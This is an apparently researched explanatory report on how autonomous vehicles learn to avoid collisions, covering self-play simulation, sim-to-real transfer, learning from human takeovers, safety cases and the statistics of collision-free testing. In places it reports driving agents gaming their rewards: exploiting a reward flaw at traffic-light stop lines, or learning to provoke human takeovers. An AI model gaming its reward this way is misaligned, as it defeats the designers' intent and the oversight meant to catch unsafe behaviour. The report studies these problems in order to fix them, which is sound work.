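DriveRL averaged 93.57 over three sets of nuPlan scenes, with and without traffic that reacts to the car. TerraZero's 94.19 is not directly comparable because it covers only reactive traffic on val14. The student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM's *navtest* scenes, against 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. NAVSIM also rates safety and progress, but its traffic does not react to the car. On HUGSIM, where the car's actions change what its cameras see next, the student scored 46.6. That was the best result so far, according to *DriveZero*, but it is far below the student's *navtest* score.

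### What companies say about their own practice

According to *DriveZero*, Xiaomi EV uses self-play to train the policies it deploys on real vehicles, because rule-based or replayed traffic does not respond to the car as real drivers do. In the training set-up the paper reports, however, DriveRL controls one car and a car-following formula controls most of the others. The company states that self-play brings little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark, whose own traffic uses a similar formula. The published scores therefore come mainly from a different set-up from the one used for deployed vehicles, which makes them limited evidence for a buyer.

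NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to car makers, offers a tool called AlpaGym for reinforcement learning in its AlpaSim simulator. NVIDIA claims in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* that AlpaGym reveals compounding errors and rare failures that recorded data miss. The claim is plausible, because a policy that chooses its own actions can drift into situations that no recorded driver entered, but it comes from a product announcement. The tool's existence does not show how many operators train with it or whether their vehicles crash less as a result.

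Independent attempts to repeat Gigaflow's results have been less successful. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy them. The policies crossed junctions without collisions in specially built tests, but they fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to make room.

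### Why a simulated skill may fail on a road

A policy can fail on a real car because the sensors, the vehicle or the other drivers differ from the simulated ones. Gigaflow and TerraZero give the policy other road users' positions and speeds as numbers. A real car has to estimate these from cameras or lidar. If its software misses a cyclist, the policy cannot steer around her, even after many simulated crashes with cyclists.

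The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator between episodes so that the policy does not depend on details that may be wrong. Gigaflow adds noise to each agent's own state, removes 40% to 50% of the map points at random, and shows each agent only its 20 nearest neighbours. This may have helped the policy in nuPlan and Waymax, whose scenes come from real sensor data with hidden objects and wrong traffic-light states. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues still say that developers would have to model sensing much more closely before using such a policy in a real vehicle.

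Training directly from simulated sensor data is harder because rendering images takes far more computing than updating positions. *DriveZero* avoids most of this computing by training the teacher without images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe et al., 2026) instead applies self-play to end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into driving decisions, and reports that performance improves in proportion to the amount of training. A third approach is to build the simulator from real images. In 2020, MIT researchers trained a policy in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded drives, and the policy then steered a full-size car along real roads. This was an early success for transfer, but it tested lane following, not whether the car could avoid other vehicles.

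Small errors in a simulated vehicle can also cause real crashes. Suppose a policy has learned to brake from 15 metres per second at 8 m/s² and stop 2 metres short of a parked van. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, the car travels another 3 metres before it slows down and hits the van at 4 metres per second. Varying the delay between 0 and 0.3 seconds in training would give the agent a reason to brake up to 4.5 metres earlier. The car would avoid the van but stop unnecessarily early whenever the brakes responded at once.

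Randomisation helps only if it varies the property that the simulator gets wrong. Gigaflow varies each vehicle's response to throttle and steering from 20% below normal to 25% above, but it limits every agent's braking to 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop. On packed snow, where it might brake at only 2 m/s², it would need about 56 metres, and training would not have prepared the policy for this. The policy also receives the varied settings as part of its observations, so engineers would have to measure or estimate them for a real car. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that randomisation does not fully solve the problem of tyre friction and suspension, and they leave tests on physical vehicles to future work.

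### When the other drivers are copies

The behaviour of other drivers is harder to randomise than the behaviour of brakes. Agents that train together can develop conventions, for example that the car on the wider road always yields. They may then avoid colliding with one another but crash into human drivers who don't know the convention. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. It rewards agents for behaving like a model trained on a lot of human driving.

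Far less human driving data may be enough. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies trained with and without a small set of recorded human drives. The table shows how often the policies caused collisions in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula.

| Maps used in self-play | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
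|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | – | – |

With few maps, half an hour of human driving data helped considerably, as did more than three hours. But 10,000 maps without any human data reduced collisions much further, so the variety of roads mattered more in this comparison. Because a formula controlled the other cars, these figures do not establish how well any of the policies would drive among real people.

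### From a simulated racetrack to a scaled junction

A hardware test can check the sensors and the vehicle together. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a simulated racetrack and transferred it to a one-tenth-scale car without further training. The policy received 170 distances covering the 90° ahead and controlled throttle and steering. It shared the track with 15 other racing cars. The agent learned to overtake in the default version, where all the cars drove in the same direction, and drove against the traffic in the other.

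The reward was 5T² per step, where T is the throttle from 0 to 1. Crashing had no explicit penalty but ended the episode, which is the hidden penalty described earlier. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that crashed lost up to 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 in future rewards, the value of continuing at full throttle. The researchers chose this over an explicit penalty so that the agent would not become too timid.

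The designers did add a penalty of 2 for turning the steering from one extreme to the other in a single step, which the simulator allows but a real car cannot do. Without the penalty, the policy would have weaved from side to side on the real track. It would have been exploiting an error in the simulator, which the designers could prevent because they already knew about the error from earlier research.

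On the real car, software removed outlying lidar readings and reduced the rest to the 170 directions the policy takes as input. The researchers then sent a second car towards it at 1 metre per second at a scaled junction. For comparison, they tested a conventional planner that repeatedly calculates the best path using a simplified model of the car. The table gives the share of ten trials in which each controller avoided a collision.

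| Controller | Other car from the right | Head-on | Other car from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Default racing policy | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Policy trained against traffic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The results show that a policy can learn from simulated crashes to avoid moving obstacles, and can then do so on a real vehicle it has never driven. But the best policy still collided in four of its ten head-on trials. With so few trials, its advantage over the default policy is uncertain. If the two were equally good, they would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

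Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the planner's poor head-on results to its slow calculations, which took 13.2 milliseconds compared with 0.2 for the policy. But two cars driving towards each other, each at 1 metre per second, get only 2.6 centimetres closer in that time, so the planner's simplified model may have mattered more. The speed was also too low to test the claim that racing teaches a policy to drive at the limits of tyre grip, because even a turn with a radius of half a metre needs a sideways acceleration of only 2 m/s² at that speed.

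### Training on near misses

An agent does not necessarily learn more from more violent crashes. If four cars close in on the agent's car from all sides, it will hit one of them whatever it does, so data from the crash cannot show which action would have been better. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep training in the range where escape is difficult but possible.

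In the CARLA simulator, a group of attacking cars and the agent trained in turn, each while the other's policy stayed fixed. The attackers first learned to trouble the agent's car, and then the agent learned to cope with them. The attackers earned reward for approaching the agent's car and blocking its way, but lost reward in proportion to the impulse of the hardest impact, which is the change in momentum it causes. With the published weight of 0.01 and CARLA's units, an attacker loses about 15 points for a bump that changes the speed of a 1,500-kilogram car by 1 metre per second, and about 150 for 10 metres per second. The attackers therefore had a reason to leave the agent a way out. As the agent improved, the attackers could learn to make the situations harder.

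Yang and colleagues tested this on a straight section of motorway with three attacking cars. During training, the attackers blocked the agent's car for long periods, but the impacts stayed fairly mild. Cars driven by CARLA's autopilot caused even milder impacts but hardly interfered, so the agent had less to learn from them. When the researchers paired ordinary reinforcement learning agents instead, the impacts were harder and the scenes tended to end early.

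Near-miss training preserves the agent's chance to learn from a good decision, but it doesn't remove collisions. The agent still received a penalty of 40 for each one, and many of the "near misses" were light impacts. To meet the strict definition, the designer would have to penalise the attackers before contact, for example with a virtual collision, and end the scene at that point.

### Hazards missing from the simulator

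Confining crashes to a simulator removes the harm they do during training, the shortage of crash data, and much of the need for caution in exploration. But it also gives up the main advantage of a real crash, which can reveal a hazard the designer never considered, such as a glass door. A simulated car won't learn about glass, however many times it crashes, if its simulator contains none or its simulated lidar wrongly detects every pane. Simulated crashes, like labels calculated from stopping distances, depend on what the designer already knows.

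Engineers can correct the simulator when a real vehicle behaves differently from the simulated one, but someone first has to drive the real vehicle to find the difference. If the policy drives, it may meet a hazard at full speed that it never practiced avoiding because the simulator left that hazard out. The team then needs a safety filter, a human driver or a very low speed, just as it would if the agent were learning on the road from the start.

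## How have real vehicles learned without crashing?

A few teams have let an agent learn on a real vehicle from the start, with an emergency brake or a person ready to stop it. In most of these projects, the stop was also the training signal, so the agent learned to drive in a way that made stops unnecessary. None of the reports gives the number of times the vehicle hit something during training, so they are better evidence that crashes were few than that there were none.

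### An emergency brake as the training signal

*SAFER*, which researchers at Apple presented in 2023, uses a small self-balancing robot that a person drives around an office. The system intervenes only when the driver's commands would lead to a collision. It then either brakes fully or makes a smaller correction from a learned policy.

The braking check comes first. The software assumes that the robot will keep its present speed and rate of turn for

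t = 0.1 + v / (2a) seconds,

where 0.1 is the system's reaction time, v is the speed and a is the hardest deceleration the robot can manage. At constant speed the robot would cover 0.1v + v² / (2a) in that time, which is its stopping distance. If the predicted path touches any point that the lidar or ultrasound has detected, the robot brakes as hard as it can. Otherwise the software repeats the check over twice the time, and if it now finds a collision, the policy corrects the driver's command.

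Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It brakes fully for anything within 17.5 centimetres along its path. The policy acts only when an obstacle is between 17.5 and 35 centimetres away, so it has about a third of a second to prevent an emergency stop.

The reward on each step is

r = −35b − 10J,

where b is 1 if the emergency brake fires on the next step and 0 otherwise. J is the cost of the command:

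J = 0.4(V − v) + 0.4(|v − v₀| + |w − w₀|) + 0.2 / D.

V is the robot's top speed, v and w are the corrected speed and rate of turn, v₀ and w₀ are the driver's, and D is the shortest distance between the predicted path and an obstacle. The cost therefore favours high speed, small changes to the driver's commands, and distance from obstacles.

For example, a vehicle might have a top speed of 1 metre per second and a driver who asks for 0.5 metres per second straight ahead. If the policy keeps that speed, turns at 0.5 radians per second and passes the obstacle at 20 centimetres, J is 1.4 and the reward is −14. If it makes the same turn but slows to 0.3 metres per second and passes at 40 centimetres, J is 1.06 and the reward is −10.6. If the first correction leads to an emergency stop, its reward drops to −49, but the formula has no term for a collision.

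The policy receives the lidar and ultrasonic distances, the robot's speed and rate of turn, and the driver's two commands. It outputs a command consisting of a throttle setting and a turn. The last stage then searches for a better command close to this one, and the robot carries out the result.

The search is a narrowed form of the dynamic window approach, a standard method that lists the speeds and turn rates the robot can reach within one reaction time, simulates the path for each combination, and picks the one with the best score. The full search compares 2,500 paths and takes 100 milliseconds. *SAFER* searches only a window around the policy's suggestion, a twentieth as wide in each dimension, and tries a tenth as many speeds and a tenth as many turn rates. It therefore compares 25 paths, spaced twice as finely, and the whole calculation takes 20 milliseconds.

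### An hour of driving and ten minutes of sabotage

The designers tested the robot in a part of the office it had not seen in training. An experienced operator drove set routes for an hour with each version of the system, then spent ten minutes trying to crash it.

| Protection | Collisions, set routes | Emergency stops, set routes | Average speed, set routes | Collisions, deliberate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
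| None | 14 | – | 0.47 m/s | Not tested |
| Braking only | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s | 5 |
| Braking and full search | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s | 2 |
| Braking and policy | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s | 3 |
| *SAFER* (braking, policy and narrowed search) | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s | 0 |

The drop from 14 collisions to 1 is too large to be luck, but the differences among the protected versions could be. If two equally safe systems had five collisions between them, the split would be 4–1 or 5–0 in three cases out of eight.

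A second experiment gives better evidence for the narrowed search. A program drove the robot at full throttle, steering from side to side in a wave, towards either a half-closed door or a person walking straight at it. *SAFER* got through in 55 of 60 trials with one collision, while the full search got through in 45 with five collisions. Such a large difference in successes would be unusual if the two were equally good.

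With braking only, the robot never got through, and it had a collision in 9 of the 30 trials with the walking person. The braking check assumes that obstacles stand still. In the example above, the robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 84 centimetres in that time, far more than the 17.5 centimetres at which the robot starts braking.

The designers collected training data partly by having a driver try to crash the robot. With only the emergency brake, the robot crashed five times in ten minutes of such attempts. An untrained policy could have added little protection, so the robot probably hit things while learning. The paper claims only to minimise crashes in training, and it doesn't give the number of crashes or the hours of driving.

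It is also unclear how much the agent learned from the brake. The robot needed 27 emergency stops with braking only and 8 once the policy was added, but the reward also included a proximity term, 0.2 / D. To separate the effects of the two signals, the designers would have had to train a second policy without the −35 penalty for emergency stops.

### A safety driver who takes over

A person can supply the same kind of signal. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, on 250 metres of private road. The agent received a camera image and the car's current speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was its forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h.

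A takeover is therefore a hidden penalty of the kind described earlier. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, a car travelling at a steady speed loses at most ten steps' worth of reward when an episode ends. This penalty was enough for the agent to learn. One version, which first compressed each image to a short list of numbers, learned to drive the whole road in 11 episodes and 15 minutes, covering only 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road. Without the compression, the agent needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the safety driver still had to take over once in the test.

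The road had no obstacles, so the car learned only to stay in its lane, but the way Kendall and colleagues handled takeovers also applies to obstacle avoidance. When the driver took control because another car wanted to use the road, an "undo" command deleted the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. In their simulator, they also found that ending episodes early, before the car was badly out of position, produced a better policy. They point out that as the agent improves, takeovers become rare and it has less to learn from, a drawback that applies to every project of this kind.

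In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive on pavements and avoid obstacles. A person walked nearby with a remote control and switched off the robot's autonomy when it hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway. They collected 17.4 kilometres of driving in six hours, with 1,926 of these disengagements, or about one every nine metres.

The method resembles the collision predictor that Kahn had earlier trained on low-speed crashes, but its network predicts the probability of a disengagement at each step of a candidate sequence of steering commands. The robot compares thousands of these sequences each time it plans.

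The records stop being useful at the moment of a takeover, because nobody knows what the robot would have done next. The training software therefore fills the rest of the sequence with random commands and labels them all as disengaged, on the assumption that no action could have rescued the robot by then. It also fills half of each training batch with examples that end in a disengagement, because these are a small part of the data.

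On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A network trained to imitate the recorded driving, excluding the last two metres before each disengagement, averaged 13.4 metres. Kendall and colleagues' method averaged 2.0 metres, but it was trained on the same fixed recordings, whereas their Twizy had learned from its own driving as it went.

Kahn and colleagues then ran the robot over another 1.3 kilometres, retrained it on the data from that run, and tested it on the same stretch. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101 to 218 metres. Disengagements therefore fell from about 13 to about 6 on a route the robot had just practised, which is weak evidence of general improvement.

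### Takeovers that come late or without need

An agent can infer from a supervisor's takeover that something was wrong, but not which action was at fault. Suppose it accelerates towards a parked van for a second, then brakes just as the supervisor takes over. If the software penalises the action at the moment of takeover, it penalises the braking rather than the earlier acceleration.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, ran into this problem with human supervisors in a driving simulator. A fixed penalty for each takeover gave worse results than one that depends on how far the agent's action differs from the human's:

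C = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions).

Each action here is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or braking. If the human steers left and brakes, both at half strength, an agent that was already doing nearly the same has a cost of almost 0, and one that was steering right and accelerating at half strength has a cost of 2. An agent that had already begun to avoid the collision is therefore hardly penalised. The formula also has a weakness, because the angle between the two actions does not depend on their strength. If the agent brakes gently in a straight line and the human brakes ten times as hard, the cost is zero.

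The method, called HACO, uses no other reward. A network learns to rate the human's action above the one it replaced, and the agent tries to choose highly rated actions. With these ratings alone, the agent could learn to provoke takeovers. Li and colleagues describe an agent that drives towards the edge of the road because the human then takes over and drives well, which raises the ratings of the situations that led there. The takeover cost, which applies only to the first step of each takeover, is meant to prevent this.

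Two of the same researchers later applied the approach to real robots. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled delivery robot in a corridor 2.5 metres wide, with boxes and other obstacles on the floor and people walking about. The robot started with no training and received only colour and depth images as input. It set its speed and rate of turn five times a second, and a person with a joystick could override it.

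When a human overrides the policy, the learning algorithm moves the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. At every step, with or without an override, it also moves the value of the executed action towards the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The policy learns to choose high-value actions and to copy the human where the human acted.

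When the human takes over late, the human's action in that situation has a value of about +1. The agent's previous action led to that situation, so its value rises too, even if it was the real mistake. The agent learns how to recover, but the formula gives it little incentive to avoid dangerous situations in the first place.

The robot still performed well after 2,000 training steps, which took about seven minutes of supervision and 15 minutes in all. The table compares it, over 20 trials of each task, with a robot trained to copy about 2,000 steps of human driving.

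| Task | Copying only | Learning from overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty corridor | 5 | 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 10 | 17 |
| Passing a walking person | 9 | 18 |
| Stopping for a person who steps out, then driving on | 12 | 20 |

A trial counted as a failure if the robot hit anything or got stuck, and Peng and colleagues do not report the two separately. The robot that copied a human driver often got stuck facing a wall, a situation the driver had presumably never been in. The other robot had been in such situations during training, and the person had shown it the way out.

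Two earlier projects used real vehicles. In one, a small racing robot learned under supervision to drive round a rectangular track without collisions, using a method called Expert Intervention Learning. In the other, a road vehicle learned to drive along a straight road. Both policies received the vehicle's position and speed instead of images. Expert Intervention Learning also copies the agent's own actions when the human lets them pass. Because the agent may already be driving badly just before a takeover, the designer has to choose how long before the takeover its actions stop counting as good, and tune that length of time carefully.

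A needless takeover marks a good action as bad, and unless someone deletes it, as the Twizy's driver could, the agent becomes more cautious than necessary. *SAFER* accepts this with its emergency brake and treats false alarms as a conservative warning.

### Deciding when to hand over

If the timing of takeovers matters this much, it may help not to leave it to the supervisor. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to decide when takeovers should happen. They started from DAgger, an imitation method in which the learner drives and an expert labels every recorded situation with the correct action. DAgger corrects the compounding errors of plain copying, but the labeling exhausts a human expert, who also finds it hard to give good steering commands to a car that does not respond to them.

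In the new version, SafeDAgger, the second network uses the camera image to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The threshold is a squared difference of 0.0025, or 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full lock one way) to +1 (full lock the other). If the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives. The software adds only those situations to the learner's earlier training examples, then retrains both networks before the next round.

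In a racing simulator, the first version of the learner drove perfectly on the test tracks when it could hand control to an expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the learner also drove perfectly without the expert.

The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and could take over instantly. Because a human would need time to take over, Zhang and Cho also trained the second network to predict the difference one second ahead, and saw a similar trend. A more serious problem for obstacle avoidance is that the threshold applies only to steering, so a learner that steers correctly but fails to brake for a stopped car would count as safe.

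Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, applied a related rule to a full-size Hyundai saloon in car parks. Software turned the camera image into a grid of free and blocked squares, and the network chose a point on the grid for the car to drive towards, with a nearer point meaning a lower speed. The expert marked their own point on a screen with a mouse, which they could do just as well while the network was driving. This avoids the difficulty of steering a car that doesn't respond to the expert's steering.

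The software compared the two points and accounted for the network's uncertainty. When the points differed too much, the car followed the expert's point and the software saved the example for training. Ahn and colleagues set the permitted difference to the largest value at which the network could not drive the car into an obstacle. They wanted it large because experts left to their own judgement step in early, and the network then encounters too few dangerous situations to learn from.

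Over five rounds of training, the network's share of the driving rose from 44% to 90%. The researchers then tested the car over 5,180 metres in three car parks, two of them new to it. They stopped the car and counted a "collision" whenever it was heading for an obstacle and came within half a metre. The network had none, although over that distance its true rate could still be as high as one in about 1,700 metres. Two conventional planners had 1.4 and 1.5 per 100 metres, but they ran without the map and route they normally use.

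This result is the most relevant to cars because it used a full-size vehicle and real obstacles. But the network learned by imitation rather than from a reward, and the method assumes stationary obstacles and no junctions.

### Missing counts

The table lists what each project on a real vehicle reported about its training.

| Project | Vehicle | Speed | Training time | Interventions | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
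| *SAFER* | Indoor robot | About 0.5 m/s in tests | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Kendall and colleagues | Two-seat electric car | Up to 2.8 m/s | 15 or 37 minutes | At most 11 or 35 | Not given |
| *LaND* | Pavement robot | About 0.8 m/s on average | 6 hours | 1,926 | Included in the interventions |
| Peng and colleagues | Delivery robot | Not given | 7 minutes of supervision | Not given | Not given |
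| Ahn and colleagues | Full-size car | 0.5 to 2.2 m/s | About half an hour | About 8 minutes of expert control | Not given |

Some of these figures are calculated from other published numbers. The Twizy had at most one takeover per episode, not counting deleted episodes. The Hyundai times are calculated from the number of saved examples, one every 0.05 seconds, and the network's share of the driving in each round.

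The last column matters most for the strict definition of learning without collision experience. *LaND* does not meet that definition, because hitting an obstacle was one of the reasons for a disengagement. The Twizy may well have met it because there was nothing on the road to hit, and the Hyundai may well have met it because of how the researchers set the threshold, but neither report states this. A team could check for collisions cheaply with an accelerometer like the one on the crashing drone.

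No vehicle with a published speed went faster than 10 km/h in training. Low speed gives the supervisor more room for error. If a takeover comes half a second late, the car travels another 1.1 metres at the Hyundai's top speed of 2.2 metres per second, but 7 metres at 14 metres per second, an ordinary speed in town. The same car would also hit an obstacle with about 40 times the energy at the higher speed.

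## What must be shown before a vehicle may explore on a road?

Most vehicles that have learned outside a simulator were too slow or too light to do much harm. A full-size car that tried new actions at town speeds could kill someone, so its operators would have to show in advance that the risk was acceptable. Regulators and standards bodies have written detailed requirements for testing automated vehicles, but these hardly cover a vehicle that is still learning.

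### Risks to people who have not agreed to them

A safety driver has accepted the risk of a training run and can refuse the next one, but a cyclist in the next lane has had no such choice. The UK Department for Transport's trial guidance, *Code of Practice* (2023), recommends that organisers explain a trial to the public and give special consideration to vulnerable people such as children and horse riders. These steps are worthwhile, but a cyclist who has read about the trial can still opt out only by avoiding the road.

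A collision with a cyclist can be undone in a simulator but not on a road. This matters most early in training, when a policy usually makes most of its mistakes and the team has the least evidence about what it will do. Learner drivers also make beginners' mistakes on roads, but unlike an untrained policy, they already know that a car must not hit a cyclist.

The main argument against refusing all real driving is that it leaves some faults for customers to find. Suppose a fault in a policy causes one crash every 10,000 kilometres. A 20,000-kilometre trial would expose it about twice, probably with a safety driver ready to step in. If the team skips the trial and sells 10,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, the same fault would cause about 15,000 crashes in the first year. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calls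 extensive testing on public roads "essential" because conditions there are so varied and unpredictable.

The hazards missing from the simulator are a good reason to drive on real roads, but a weaker reason to explore on them. A supervised vehicle running a fixed policy would encounter those hazards too. Exploration adds data about actions the current policy would not choose, but a team can collect much of that data elsewhere, for example by having a test driver brake hard on a wet track.

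The reactions of other people are harder to reproduce. A team might want to know whether drivers are more likely to make room if the car signals five seconds before a lane change instead of three. The agent could learn this on a road by choosing between two actions that the team has already shown to be acceptable. The team would be requesting far less than permission for the agent to learn driving from scratch in traffic, and this is the only kind of exploration on public roads that the reply supports.

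### A safety case for fifty episodes

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides that claim into subclaims and gives evidence for each. The Department for Transport expects organisers to write a safety case before a trial and defines safety as "the absence of unreasonable risk".

In a hypothetical training run, a car learns to change lanes on a closed two-lane track, driving at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The only other vehicle is a foam copy of a car on a remotely driven platform. A filter checks every action, a safety driver sits at the wheel, and nobody else is on the track. After every 50 episodes, software trains a new version of the policy on the recorded data.

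The top claim is that the car can carry out the next 50 episodes on this track, in dry weather and at up to 15 metres per second, without unreasonable risk to anyone.

| Part | Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption that defeats the subclaim if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensors detect the foam car wherever a lane change could bring the two together | They found it in all 600 test positions, at gaps of 15 to 80 metres | Nothing else is on the track, such as a deer or a fallen cone |
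| Filter | The filter blocks every action that would leave the car unable to avoid the foam car | A proof for stated braking and steering limits, and 200 deliberately dangerous commands on the track | The tyres grip as well as they did in the tests |
| Fallback | If the main computer fails, a separate controller stops the car in its lane | Engineers cut the power and unplugged sensors at every test speed | No single fault disables both the computer and the controller |
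| Human takeover | The driver can regain control within one second | Measured responses to faults that the driver did not expect | The driver is still paying attention late in the shift |
| Policy updates | No new version drives until it has passed a fixed set of checks | A log of versions, simulated tests, and a first run at 3 metres per second | The checks cover whatever the new version does differently |

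The subclaims depend on one another. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are side by side in the middle of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, with 1.7 metres between them. In an ordinary lane change that takes 3.5 seconds, a car moves sideways at an average of 1 metre per second. If one of the cars starts to move across at the wrong moment, a driver who responds in one second has 0.7 metres left to correct it.

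An exploring policy may turn much more sharply. If the car points 15° towards the next lane at 15 metres per second, it moves sideways at 3.9 metres per second and touches the foam car after 0.44 seconds. The driver takes one second to respond, which is too slow, so the subclaim about human takeover holds only while the filter prevents sharp turns, and the driver may not be able to compensate if the filter fails. A separate limiter that kept the car within 4° of the lane's direction would hold the sideways speed to about 1 metre per second and give the driver time to respond.

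The failure rates of the filter and the driver can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. In that case, if the filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and the driver fails to correct one in 100, the combined rate is one in 100,000. But an unexpectedly wet track could affect both. The filter would allow the car too close to the foam car, and a driver who had got used to dry braking might react too late.

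*Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, a specification from BSI, Britain's national standards body, deals with the same link between driver and vehicle, including evidence that the override works well enough for a trial to rely on it, even in emergencies. It assumes a safety driver inside the vehicle who watches continuously and can intervene at once.

### How a policy update can invalidate the evidence

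Suppose version 7 of the policy always left at least 40 metres between the car and the foam car when it changed lanes. From the next 50 episodes, the agent learns that it earns more reward by pulling in closer, and version 8 leaves a gap of 8 metres. The engineers tested the sensors only at gaps of 15 metres or more. The evidence for the sensing subclaim no longer covers the gaps at which the car drives, even though no part of the car itself has changed.

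The evidence about human takeover can also become outdated. If the driver practised with a version that drifted slowly out of its lane, the measured response times may not apply to a version that turns abruptly. A driver who has watched several good versions may trust the next one too much.

Other evidence remains valid after a policy update. The proof behind the filter applies to any action a policy proposes, provided the sensor readings and the assumed braking are correct. The measured stopping distances and the tests of the fallback controller don't depend on the policy either. A team can therefore repeat fewer tests by basing as much of its case as possible on this evidence. In the example, the filter could block any lane change that would leave a gap of less than 15 metres until engineers had tested the sensors at shorter range. Version 8 could still propose pulling in with a gap of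 8 metres, but the filter would block the manoeuvre.

Repeated checks slow learning. The toy cars of Liang and colleagues replaced their networks every three minutes. If each replacement had needed an hour of checks, training would have taken 21 times as long. Updating only after every 50 episodes makes the agent learn more slowly than it could, but gives the team time to examine every version. If a car changed its network while driving, the team would have no time to examine each version.

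### What zero collisions prove

Suppose every episode has the same probability p of a collision, and the episodes are independent. The probability of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 1,000 episodes without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A car that crashed in 0.3% of its episodes would complete 1,000 of them without a crash about one time in twenty. A single collision in 1,000 episodes raises the bound to about 0.47%, and the team would need about 1,580 episodes in total, with no further collisions, to bring it back to 0.3%.

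In the hypothetical run, 1,000 episodes would include 20 versions of the policy, so the 0.3% bound applies to their average collision rate. The latest version has driven only 50 episodes. If none of them had a collision, the bound on that version's collision rate is 5.8%. Both bounds apply to the car with its filter and safety driver, not to the policy alone.

Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation for deaths on American roads. If C is the required confidence and R the probability of driving one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed is

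n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If each episode on the invented track covers 300 metres, 1,000 episodes add up to 186 miles, about a millionth of the 275 million required.

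Measuring the death rate of imperfect cars requires even more driving than showing that perfect cars have a rate below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. This would take about 400 years and cause about 96 deaths. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before vehicles go on sale.

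Crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so it takes less driving to set an upper limit on the crash rate. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that this rate may be the more useful measure because seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. He read from RAND's graph that about a million failure-free miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. (The formula gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, and 0.8 million if unreported crashes are included.) Seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians, however, so an exploring car that rarely crashes could still be too dangerous if most of its crashes involve people on foot.

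Near misses provide evidence sooner. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. The study used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers to test how well different measures separate crashes from normal driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

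These measures are less informative if the agent's reward includes them. An agent that loses reward whenever its time to collision drops below two seconds will learn to keep it above two seconds, perhaps without becoming safer in other ways. A team using near misses as evidence should therefore count at least one kind that the reward leaves out.

### Standards for systems that learn

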